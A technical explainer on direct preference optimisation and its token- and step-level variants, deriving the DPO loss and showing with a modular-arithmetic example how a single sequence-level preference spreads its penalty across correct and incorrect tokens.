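# Token-level versus sequence-level preference optimisation: how DPO, Step-DPO and TDPO assign credit for errors in generated text

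## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and the problem of credit assignment

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the usual way of fitting a model to human judgements. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; latest edition September 2026) reports that developers of leading models still use DPO and its relatives because they are simple, even though reinforcement learning did slightly better in several comparisons.

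The judge marks each answer as a whole, and the training data do not record the reason, which may be one wrong number in a page of correct algebra or a style that runs through every sentence. Several later methods try to assign credit more precisely. TDPO (token-level DPO) controls the model's drift from the reference model at every token, Step-DPO compares single steps of reasoning, and other methods give some tokens more weight than others. All of them modify the DPO loss, which is derived below.

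### Tokens, policies and reference models

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Generating an answer means drawing a token from that distribution, appending it to the text and repeating. Researchers call a model viewed this way a "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, and write it $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers.

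The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything in the answer before it. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 has probability 0.04. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities are −0.693, −0.223 and −2.303, and they add up to −3.219, the logarithm of 0.04, with most of the total coming from the unlikely third token.

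Preference training normally starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Trainers keep a frozen copy of that model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and measure change against it. A token's log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. A positive log-ratio means training has made the token more likely. Like log-probabilities, the log-ratios of an answer's tokens add up to the log-ratio of the whole answer.

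### From preferences to the DPO loss

To learn from pairs, one needs some assumption about how judgements arise. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score $r(x, y)$, its reward, and makes the chance that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depend only on the difference in reward:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

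Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95%.

In RLHF, trainers first fit a separate reward model to the pairs. They then use reinforcement learning to search for the policy that does best on this objective:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

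The left-hand term is the average reward of the policy's own answers to prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The right-hand term penalises the policy for diverging from the reference model. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another by averaging the log-ratio between them over samples from the distribution named first. It is zero only when the two are identical, and its value depends on their order. For a 90/10 split and a 50/50 split, it is 0.37 with the 90/10 split first and 0.51 with the 50/50 split first. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing text that the reward model scores inaccurately, or produce only a handful of high-scoring answers. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

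Rafailov and colleagues noticed that some algebra makes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning unnecessary. The objective has an exact solution. Dividing it by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and absorbing the reward into the reference distribution leaves the KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution, plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$ at all. The minimum therefore lies where $\pi$ equals that distribution:

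$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy is thus the reference model with every answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward. $Z(x)$ is the normalising term, the sum of those reweighted probabilities over all possible answers, which brings the total back to one. Suppose that only two answers exist, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards 1 and 0. With $\beta = 1$ the best policy gives the better answer 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ more than 99.99%. (Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.)

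Computing $Z(x)$ is hopeless in practice, since the sum runs over every text the model could write. But one can solve the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains expresses the probability of a preference through the policy and the reference model alone, and training can look directly for the policy that makes the recorded preferences most probable. This is the DPO loss:

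$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(u)\big], \qquad u = \beta\, s_\theta(y_w) - \beta\, s_\theta(y_l)$$

In this formula $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one (w for win, l for lose). The summed log-ratio of an answer $y$, given the prompt $x$, is $s_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the pairs, and $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are as before. An answer's implicit reward is $\beta$ times its summed log-ratio, and the margin, $u$, is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. The policy and the reference model are identical when training begins, so $u$ is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. Training adjusts $\theta$ to widen the margin, and at $u = 2$ the loss is about 0.127.

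Dropping $Z(x)$ is harmless, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same best policy. However, the derivation does not address how the reward is divided among tokens. The reward $r(x, y)$ applies to a complete answer, and $u$ is a difference between two totals. A margin of 2 yields the same loss whether one token contributes all of it or two hundred tokens contribute 0.01 each. A single pair constrains the total but not its division among tokens, which only regularities across many pairs can narrow down.

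### Credit assignment

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each part of an answer should gain or lose from a judgement of the whole. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) surveys 69 papers on this problem in reinforcement learning for language models, and asks which tokens, reasoning steps or tool calls were responsible for the outcome when the only feedback comes at the end. The problem gets harder as answers get longer, because one judgement has to cover every token. An answer to an easy mathematics problem has about 500 tokens, while a solution to a hard competition problem can have more than 30,000. Some widely used reinforcement learning methods give every token the same credit, which Zhang calls a crude approximation that still works for shorter texts.

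Zhang defines the credit of a unit, such as a token or a step, as the expected difference in final reward between keeping the unit and replacing it with an alternative drawn from a stated distribution. The comparison holds the preceding text fixed and continues both versions under the same rules. Credit therefore depends on the choice of alternatives and on the model that writes the continuations, so a token has no single true credit until both are specified.

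There is some direct evidence that locating a fault helps. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write less toxic text. One version received a single reward for the whole output, and another received a reward after each sentence. The average toxicity of the worst of four samples was 0.192 before this training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. The experiment used reinforcement learning, not DPO, and outputs of at most 48 tokens. Toxicity is also a favourable case because it often sits in particular words.

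Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on tasks where people mostly judge a text as a whole: positive film reviews, summaries of Reddit posts and single replies in a dialogue. But for multi-step problems, the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) suggests that preferences over final outcomes may be insufficient because they overlook the credit due to individual steps. In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) argue more specifically that most wrong solutions start out right and contain their first error somewhere in the middle, so rejecting the whole solution also rejects the correct steps before the error.

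### A worked example

Lai and colleagues illustrate this with a problem in modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders. It asks for the least positive integer $x$ such that $x + 4609$ leaves a remainder of 2104 on division by 12. Taken literally this is impossible, since such a remainder is always below 12. The intended meaning is that $x + 4609$ and 2104 leave the same remainder, written $x + 4609 \equiv 2104 \pmod{12}$. The model's answer goes, in substance, as follows:

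1. The condition is $x + 4609 \equiv 2104 \pmod{12}$.
2. Therefore $x \equiv 2104 - 4609 \pmod{12}$.
3. The subtraction gives $2104 - 4609 = -2505$.
4. To reach a positive number, keep adding 12: $-2505 + 12 \cdot 210 = 30$.
5. So $x \equiv 30 \pmod{12}$.
6. The least positive $x$ that fits is 6.

The correct answer is 3. Steps 1 to 3 are right. Step 4 is wrong because $12 \cdot 210$ is 2520, and $-2505 + 2520$ is 15, not 30. Steps 5 and 6 follow correctly from 30, which leaves remainder 6. The same two steps would have given 3 if step 4 had ended in 15.

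The plan in step 4 was sound too. Adding a multiple of 12 never changes the remainder, and adding 210 twelves is enough to get above zero (209 would have given 3 directly). Only the number after the last equals sign is wrong, which is one or two tokens in an answer of well over a hundred. A preference pair with this answer and a correct one marks the whole of this answer as rejected.

Even a comparison confined to step 4 does not isolate the wrong number. The correct step 4 that Lai and colleagues use divides −2505 by 12, finds a remainder of −9 and adds 12 to get 3. The faulty step uses repeated addition, so the pair favours division as well as the correct result. The preference for division may carry some useful signal. The faulty step does a multiplication and an addition in one line, whereas the division method writes out its intermediate results, and a model prone to slips might well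 succeed more often that way. If so, the opening words of the faulty step could deserve some blame under Zhang's definition, although nothing in them is false.

### Four kinds of fault

The "30" in step 4 is a local error, and correcting it fixes the rest. Methods that single out steps or tokens are best suited to errors like this. In ordinary prose, it is harder to agree on where an error is. When Wu and colleagues had annotators mark errors in long answers, exact agreement on where an error began and ended was low, but annotators agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error. In *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), two groups of annotators marked error spans in the same machine translations. One group marked an average of 0.45 spans per segment and the other marked 1.00.

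Steps 5 and 6 contain inherited errors, since each follows from the line above but reaches a false conclusion. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a paper on models that score reasoning steps, treats the correctness of such steps as ill-defined when they are judged individually. It instead labels the whole solution up to each step, so every label after the first error is "wrong". *Beyond the First Error* (2025) does label the later steps individually, marking a step incorrect if it builds on the mistake and correct if it repairs the mistake or makes a sound fresh start. The choice matters for training because a policy assigns probabilities given the preceding text, so making "6" less likely after "$x \equiv 30$" discourages a valid inference. But the best continuation after a mistake is a correction, and training that never penalises building on the mistake does less to teach the model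 to correct it.

Other faults are spread across the whole answer. Lambert contrasts two replies to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt one says to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, and a warmer one begins by acknowledging the stress. Neither contains an error, and changing any one word of the blunt reply would leave it blunt. Judging the answer as a whole suits this kind of fault fairly well, while a method that searches for a single token at fault will not find one.

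An omission cannot be located at any token in the text. When Kocmi and colleagues designed a scheme in which annotators highlight errors in a translation, they added a special "missing" tag because annotators cannot highlight a phrase that the translator left out. Wu and colleagues likewise let annotators apply the label for incomplete information only to an entire answer, and asked them to mark the missing facts in the source passage. Every token of an incomplete answer may be true and well placed. The error could most nearly be assigned to the token that ended the answer too soon, or to one that moved on to the next point while something remained to be said, but neither is wrong in itself.

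## How DPO spreads one verdict over every token

The DPO loss treats local, inherited, diffuse and missing faults alike, because the only judgement it uses from each pair is which answer was preferred. A language model can change an answer's probability only by changing the probabilities of individual tokens, so training has to divide that judgement among them. The gradient of the loss determines how it is divided. A gradient lists how steeply a quantity rises with each of the network's adjustable numbers, and each training step moves those numbers against the gradient of the loss.

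### The gradient, token by token

For a single pair the loss is $-\log \sigma(u)$, and its derivative with respect to the margin $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The margin is $\beta$ times a difference between two sums of log-ratios. The reference model is frozen, so its log-probabilities are constants and vanish on differentiation. What remains is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-u)\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\right]$$

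where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced TDPO, write the same thing compactly as $-\sigma(-u)\nabla_\theta u$. In the long form, every chosen token gets a push upwards and every rejected token a push downwards, and the coefficient $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$ is the same for all of them. A push is only one token's contribution to the update. The contributions interact, and the chosen answer as a whole can even lose probability.

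The factor $\sigma(-u)$ is the chance that the rejected answer would win, according to the Bradley–Terry model and the current implicit rewards. It is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly and shrinks as the ranking improves:

| Margin $u$ | $\sigma(-u)$ | Coefficient on every token, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.088 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.012 |
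| 5 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likens this factor to an adaptive learning rate, since it concentrates training on pairs the model has not yet learned. It seems to matter in practice, because the language model could degenerate when Rafailov and colleagues removed it.

"Ranking wrongly" here refers to the implicit rewards, which measure change from the reference model. Every pair therefore starts at $u = 0, even if the reference model already gave the chosen answer a far higher probability. A high margin at the end of training is also relative to the reference model. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found that the rejected answer still had the higher average log-probability per token in almost half of the training pairs that a DPO-trained model's implicit rewards ranked correctly.

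The constant $\beta$ appears twice in the gradient, once in front of $\sigma(-u)$ and once inside $u$. To reach a margin of 2 with $\beta = 0.1$, the summed log-ratios of the two answers must differ by 20, and with $\beta = 0.01$ by 200. A smaller $\beta$ therefore makes each update weaker, but the updates continue for much longer. The usual optimisers rescale each step by the recent size of the gradients, which undoes most of the weakening. So lowering $\beta$ mostly increases the total update, on right and wrong tokens alike.

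The coefficient has no term for a token's position or correctness, so in the modular arithmetic answer, the correct "−2505" in step 3 and the wrong "30" in step 4 get the same coefficient. Some reinforcement learning methods also spread credit evenly, like GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which scores each of several sampled answers against their average. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO does this when rewards depend only on the final output.

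### Why equal coefficients do not mean equal changes

At each position the network computes a score for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, the logit $z_v$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, $p_v = e^{z_v} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. The log-probability of the token that actually stands in the answer, $y$, is then $z_y - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, and differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_v} = -p_v \quad (v \neq y)$$

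The size of the gradient on a token's own logit is thus the shared coefficient times $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the token. The factor $1 - p$ is 0.01 for a token at 0.99 and 0.6 for a token at 0.4, sixty times as large. This is intuitive for chosen tokens, since a token at 0.99 has almost no room to rise. A rejected token at 0.99 has plenty of room to fall, but a small change in its logit in either direction barely alters its probability, because the softmax is nearly flat there.

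The second derivative shows how pushing a rejected token down raises every other token at that position in proportion to its current probability. Penalising "30" after "$-2505 + 12 \cdot 210 =$" therefore favours the other numbers to which the model already gave high probability, and the correct answer, 15, gains most only if it was the leading alternative. In *GAW-PO*, which proposes a way of weighting rejected tokens, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) add up the absolute changes over the whole vocabulary and get $2(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the rejected token's probability. A near-certain token therefore sends little signal back into the network.

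Training changes every layer of the network, not only the logits. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves that at every layer the size of a single token's gradient lies between two multiples of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. The proof assumes that each layer stretches small changes by a factor between fixed limits. It is written for GRPO, but the objective enters only as a multiplier on each token's term, so DPO's coefficient can be substituted. Each bound multiplies one constant per layer, so the two bounds may be far apart in a deep network. The paper's measurement is more persuasive than the bounds. In a 7-billion-parameter model learning logic puzzles, the size of the gradient over all parameters was roughly proportional to $1 - p$.

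Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, found the same pattern in preference training. Most tokens produced small gradients and a few produced very large ones, with less probable tokens tending to produce larger gradients. They then used SimPO, a relative of DPO described below, to train a model on three versions of the same data. One version used all tokens, another used only tokens with above-average probability for their answer, and the third used only those with below-average probability. All three models learned to tell chosen from rejected answers on the tokens they used. But training on the high-probability tokens didn't improve the model's replies, while training on the low-probability tokens improved them more than training on all tokens. For chat replies, then, the tokens that get small gradients from DPO seem to matter little to judges.

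The penalty on a near-certain correct token has little effect on that token, but penalties on neighbouring tokens can still change its probability because all tokens share the same network. When Yang and colleagues updated their model using only tokens with a probability below 0.25, the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 changed more than when the model was updated on those tokens themselves. Slightly under half of the most likely tokens in successful answers moved in the intended direction.

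### One wrong token in 120

Suppose a rejected answer has 120 tokens, about as many as the modular arithmetic solution, and only one is wrong. With $\beta = 0.1$, the coefficient at the start of training is $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, and DPO applies it to all 120 tokens. Measured by token count, 1/120 of the downward push, or 0.8%, falls on the wrong token.

The factor $1 - p$ shifts the balance. Let it average 0.1 over the 119 other tokens, as it might in fluent text where most words follow predictably, and let it be 0.6 for the wrong one. The push on the wrong token's own logit is $0.05 \times 0.6 = 0.03$, and the average push on the others is 0.005. The wrong token's share is then

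$$\frac{0.6}{119 \times 0.1 + 0.6} = \frac{0.6}{12.5} = 4.8\%$$

That is nearly six times its share by count, but over 95% of the penalty still falls on tokens that are not wrong. (The figures add up the sizes of pushes at different positions. How far the network's parameters move also depends on whether those pushes reinforce or oppose one another.)

This share is sensitive to the model's confidence and the solution's length. If the model gave the wrong number a probability of 0.9, the factor for that token is 0.1, the same as the average, and the share drops back to 0.8%. A confident mistake, arguably the kind most in need of correction, then gets no more weight than an average token. If instead the model was more confident about the other tokens, with an average $1 - p$ of 0.02, the share rises to 20%. In a 30,000-token solution with the original averages, it falls to 0.02%.

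The factor $1 - p$ depends on how improbable a token was under the model, which is a poor guide to whether the token is wrong. At the start of a sentence, a model may give "Therefore" and "So" a probability of 0.4 each, and whichever it writes gets the same push as the wrong number. Arithmetic slips may well be more common among low-probability tokens, in which case $1 - p$ helps by giving them a larger push. But harmless choices of wording are also more common among those tokens, and there are usually many more of them than slips.

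### When the two answers begin alike

So far the rejected answer has stood alone, but the chosen answer can cancel some of its penalties. Let the first $k$ tokens of the two answers be identical, and write $\rho_t(y)$ for the log-ratio of the token at position $t$ in answer $y$. For every $t \leq k$ the token is the same in both answers, and so is all the text before it. Each model therefore gives it the same probability in both, and $\rho_t(y_w) = \rho_t(y_l)$. Each of these terms enters the margin once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

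$$u = \beta \sum_{t=k+1}^{T_w} \rho_t(y_w) \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=k+1}^{T_l} \rho_t(y_l)$$

The shared terms are equal for all values of the network's parameters, so their gradients cancel too. Moving the shared prefix into the prompt would not change the loss. The prefix's probability can still change during training, because the same parameters produce every token, but DPO does not penalise that change.

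At the first token where the two answers differ, the chosen and rejected tokens come from the same distribution, so the difference between their log-probabilities is the difference between their logits, $z_w - z_l$. The factor $1 - p$ drops out. The gradient step pushes the chosen token's logit up and the rejected token's logit down, each with the full coefficient, and leaves every other logit at that position alone. This is the only position where the pair contains both a token to avoid and the token to write instead.

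After the two answers diverge, each token follows different text, so the updates no longer cancel exactly, even if both answers later contain the same sentence. DPO pushes that sentence's probability up in the preferred answer's context and down in the rejected one's. These pushes nearly cancel if the network treats the two contexts similarly, but that isn't guaranteed.

DPO therefore penalises correct early steps when the two answers in a pair were written separately, as they normally are. In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues outline, the reference model writes two complete answers to each prompt and a judge compares them. Two such answers usually diverge within a few words.

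In the modular arithmetic problem, the tokens DPO penalises depend on which correct answer is paired with the faulty one. A separately written correct answer might begin, "We need 12 to divide $x + 2505$. Since 2505 leaves remainder 9, $x$ must be 3." This shares no opening with the faulty answer, so DPO penalises the faulty answer's correct steps 1 to 3 along with the rest. Lai and colleagues' correct version instead keeps those three steps word for word and turns to division at step 4. Steps 1 to 3 then cancel, but all of steps 4 to 6 remain in the loss, including the valid inferences drawn from 30. The closest correct answer would copy the faulty one up to the last equals sign in step 4, write 15 instead of 30, and continue to the correct answer of 3.

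For a rough estimate, suppose steps 1 to 3 take up 70 of the 120 tokens, the text from "30" to the end takes up 25, and the earlier values of $1 - p$ still apply except where the answers diverge.

| Chosen answer | Rejected tokens left after cancellation | Share of the push on "30" |
|---|---|---|
| Written separately | 120 | 4.5% |
| Same steps 1 to 3, then division | 50 | 9% |
| Same up to "30", then 15 | 25 | 29% |

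In the middle row, the first word of step 4 gets a larger push than the wrong number, because the two answers diverge at that word and the full coefficient applies there. Training on this pair therefore reinforces a preference for division more strongly than it reinforces the correct sum. The pair in the last row targets the error much more precisely, but someone had to find the error before writing it, and about 70% of the push still goes to text that follows from the mistake.

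### Answer length

DPO sums log-ratios without dividing by the number of tokens, so long answers count for more in the margin $u$. If training lowers the log-ratio of every rejected token by 0.05, then with $\beta = 0.1$ a 400-token answer adds 2 to $u$ and a 100-token answer adds 0.5. The model can therefore lower the loss on a long answer through tiny changes to every token. As it does, $\sigma(-u)$ falls, which weakens the gradient on all the tokens, including the wrong one. A long rejected answer paired with a short chosen one also contributes many more gradient terms that lower token probabilities than terms that raise them.

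SimPO, the method of Meng and colleagues, scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. It dispenses with the reference model and asks the chosen answer to win by at least a fixed amount $\gamma$. The loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $m$ plays the part of $u$:

$$m = \beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma, \qquad a_w = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}, \quad a_l = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

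Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$, so $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the two averages. Each chosen token now has the coefficient $\beta\,\sigma(-m)/|y_w|$ and each rejected token $\beta\,\sigma(-m)/|y_l|$. The coefficients in an answer sum to $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ whatever its length, whereas in DPO the sum grows with every token.

Meng and colleagues divide by length because a longer text nearly always has a lower total log-probability. If the score were that total, a long chosen answer would start with a much lower score than a short rejected one, and training would have to inflate the probability of long text to make up the difference. They tested this by removing the division from SimPO, and the resulting 7-billion-parameter model produced long, repetitive text. Its length-corrected win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, compared with 15.1% for DPO, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a judge model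 compares replies with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

DPO is less exposed to this problem than SimPO without the division by length, because subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes much of the effect of length. The correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for that version of SimPO, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. Meng and colleagues report that DPO's outputs were nonetheless about as long as SimPO's, or slightly shorter.

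As a remedy for poor credit assignment, dividing by length achieves nothing. It divides every term in an answer by the same number, so one wrong token in 120 still has 1/120 of the push by count. It also undoes the cancellation of shared prefixes. A token in the prefix now gets a net coefficient of

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\right)$$

which is zero only if the answers are equally long. When the correct solution is the longer one, perhaps because it writes out its intermediate results, SimPO pushes the shared correct steps down.

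### What averaging over many pairs can do

For a single pair, DPO penalises every token in the rejected answer after the shared prefix, with more weight on tokens the model was less sure of. This is reasonable when the fault runs through the whole answer, as with a curt tone. When the fault is a slip in arithmetic, most of the penalty falls on tokens that did not cause it, and DPO relies on other pairs to correct this.

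The correction works by counting. Early in training every pair has nearly the same coefficient, so the total push on some recurring feature of the text depends roughly on how often it appears in chosen answers minus how often it appears in rejected ones. Imagine 1,000 pairs of solutions to remainder problems:

| Feature | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct subtraction | 900 | 850 | +50 |
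| Plan of adding 12 repeatedly | 150 | 400 | −250 |
| Slip in arithmetic | 20 | 400 | −380 |

The correct subtraction ends up with a small net reward, although DPO penalised it 850 times. The slip ends up with a large net penalty, without anyone having to mark it as an error. This contrast grows with more data, because the net push on a harmless phrase that appears in chosen or rejected answers at random grows with the square root of the number of pairs, while the push against a fault found only in rejected answers grows in direct proportion. After 100 pairs, the two pushes are roughly 10 and 100, and after 10,000 pairs they are roughly 100 and 10,000.

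Repeated addition is a harder case because it is a sound plan, but DPO penalises it when it appears alongside the slip, as it often does. As training goes on, $\sigma(-u)$ can help to separate the two. The model now misranks the pairs in which a correct solution by repeated addition won, so their coefficients stay high and their updates make the plan more likely again. Logistic regression separates correlated causes in the same way, and both methods need the causes to occur separately in some examples. If every solution that used repeated addition also contained a slip, no number of such pairs would be enough to tell which of the two the judges disliked.

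The fault must also recur in a form that the network can recognise. The token "30" is wrong after this sum but right after many others, so penalising it here teaches nothing general about "30". For updates from different problems to add up, the network has to represent something like "this result does not match the sum" in a similar way across different numbers. A model that can check the arithmetic internally may have such a representation. If it cannot, the updates from different errors have little in common, and averaging them does little to isolate the fault. Stock phrases, refusals and formatting habits are easier to isolate because the same tokens recur in similar contexts.

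The form of the DPO loss allows different tokens to receive different credit. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) prove that DPO can represent any set of token-level rewards, up to differences that affect neither the preferences nor the best policy. The proof assumes that judges' preferences depend on the sum of those rewards. They add that how close the learned credit comes to the true rewards depends on the training data. Experiments are needed to show whether trained models do assign lower implicit rewards to wrong tokens.

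An experiment by Dutulescu and colleagues gives some idea of how much the even spreading hurts performance. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 209,000 pairs, with a very small $\beta$ of 0.002 and a learning rate five times the one they gave DPO in their main comparison. Under these settings, the model trained with ordinary DPO lost nearly all its ability on their benchmarks. Multiplying every rejected token's term by 0.489 prevented most of the damage and gave an average score of 45.7 over 11 benchmarks. Weights with about the same average, but lower for rejected tokens whose penalty would work against the chosen answers, raised the score to 47.8, while random weights gave 44.5.

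Much of the harm, then, came from how far training pushed probabilities down, and a smaller part from which tokens it pushed down. Selective weights helped most in programming, where the score on one benchmark was 75.4, compared with 62.4 with the uniform factor. A rejected program can share most of its correct structure with the chosen one, so there is a lot of correct code to protect. In mathematics, selective weights made no clear difference, although they should be most useful there because errors can be single slips. Either averaging over so many pairs had already dealt with the slips, or the weights did not pick them out.

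## Why correct text can lose probability under DPO

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two answers, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Suppose training lowers the chosen answer's summed log-ratio from 0 to −5, which makes the model about 150 times less likely to write it, and lowers the rejected answer's from 0 to −25. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin rises to 2 and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.127. The loss would drop by the same amount if the chosen answer's log-ratio had risen by 5 and the rejected answer's had fallen by 15.

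In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls even as the loss falls. Probabilities over all possible answers sum to one, so any total probability lost by the chosen and rejected answers goes to other answers. This is harmless if those answers are as good as the chosen one, as they often are in chat. It is riskier in mathematics, where few answers are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four papers in which DPO tended to harm performance in mathematics and reasoning.

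Even when the chosen answer is more probable after training than before, it may contribute little to the margin. In *ACPO* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, the implicit reward of the chosen answers rose early in DPO training and then declined to about +2, while that of the rejected answers fell to −25.

### How the two gradients interact

Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities. One small DPO update moves the network's parameters by $C(g_w - g_l)$, where $C$ is the step size times $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$. To a first approximation, each answer's log-probability changes by the inner product of its own gradient with that movement:

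$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The difference between the two changes is $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the margin grows. But each answer's change also depends on $g_w \cdot g_l$, which is large when the parameter changes that raise one answer also raise the other. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this dependence gradient entanglement. Some invented values show the possible outcomes, in units of $C$:

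| $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ | $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ | $g_w \cdot g_l$ | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

The middle row shows likelihood displacement. It requires the rejected answer to have the larger gradient, which Yuan and colleagues often observed. This probably becomes more common as DPO proceeds, because training makes the rejected tokens less probable, and less probable tokens tend to produce larger gradients. In the bottom row, the rejected answer gains probability too, which is a problem if the aim was to stop the model from writing it.

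### Two answers that differ in one number

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues observed in *Smaug* (2024) that chosen answers lost probability when the two answers in each pair differed by only a few tokens. Their explanation assumes that the model assigns the identical text after the difference a higher probability in the chosen answer than in the rejected one. This is plausible if a correct number makes the text that follows more natural.

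In step 4 of the modular arithmetic problem, the chosen version ends "= 15, which is positive" and the rejected version ends "= 30, which is positive". The text up to the equals sign is the same in both, so its contributions to the DPO loss cancel. Suppose the model then gives 15 a probability of 0.5 and 30 a probability of 0.4. DPO raises the logit of 15 and lowers that of 30 by the same amount. If that amount is one unit, the log-probability of 15 rises by $1 - 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9$.

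Now take a token after the number, such as "positive", and suppose for simplicity that the model has only one alternative to it. Let its probability be 0.8 after 15 and 0.6 after 30. The chosen answer pushes its logit up by $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, and the rejected answer pushes it down by $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. If the network shares these updates fully between the two contexts, the downward push wins, and the token's log-probability after 15 falls by 0.08. In practice only a fraction $\kappa$ of the rejected answer's push carries over to the chosen answer's context, and the result depends on that fraction:

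| Fraction carried over, $\kappa$ | Change per later token | Later tokens needed to outweigh the gain of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.08 | 12 |
| 0.75 | −0.04 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.25 | +0.04 | no number is enough |

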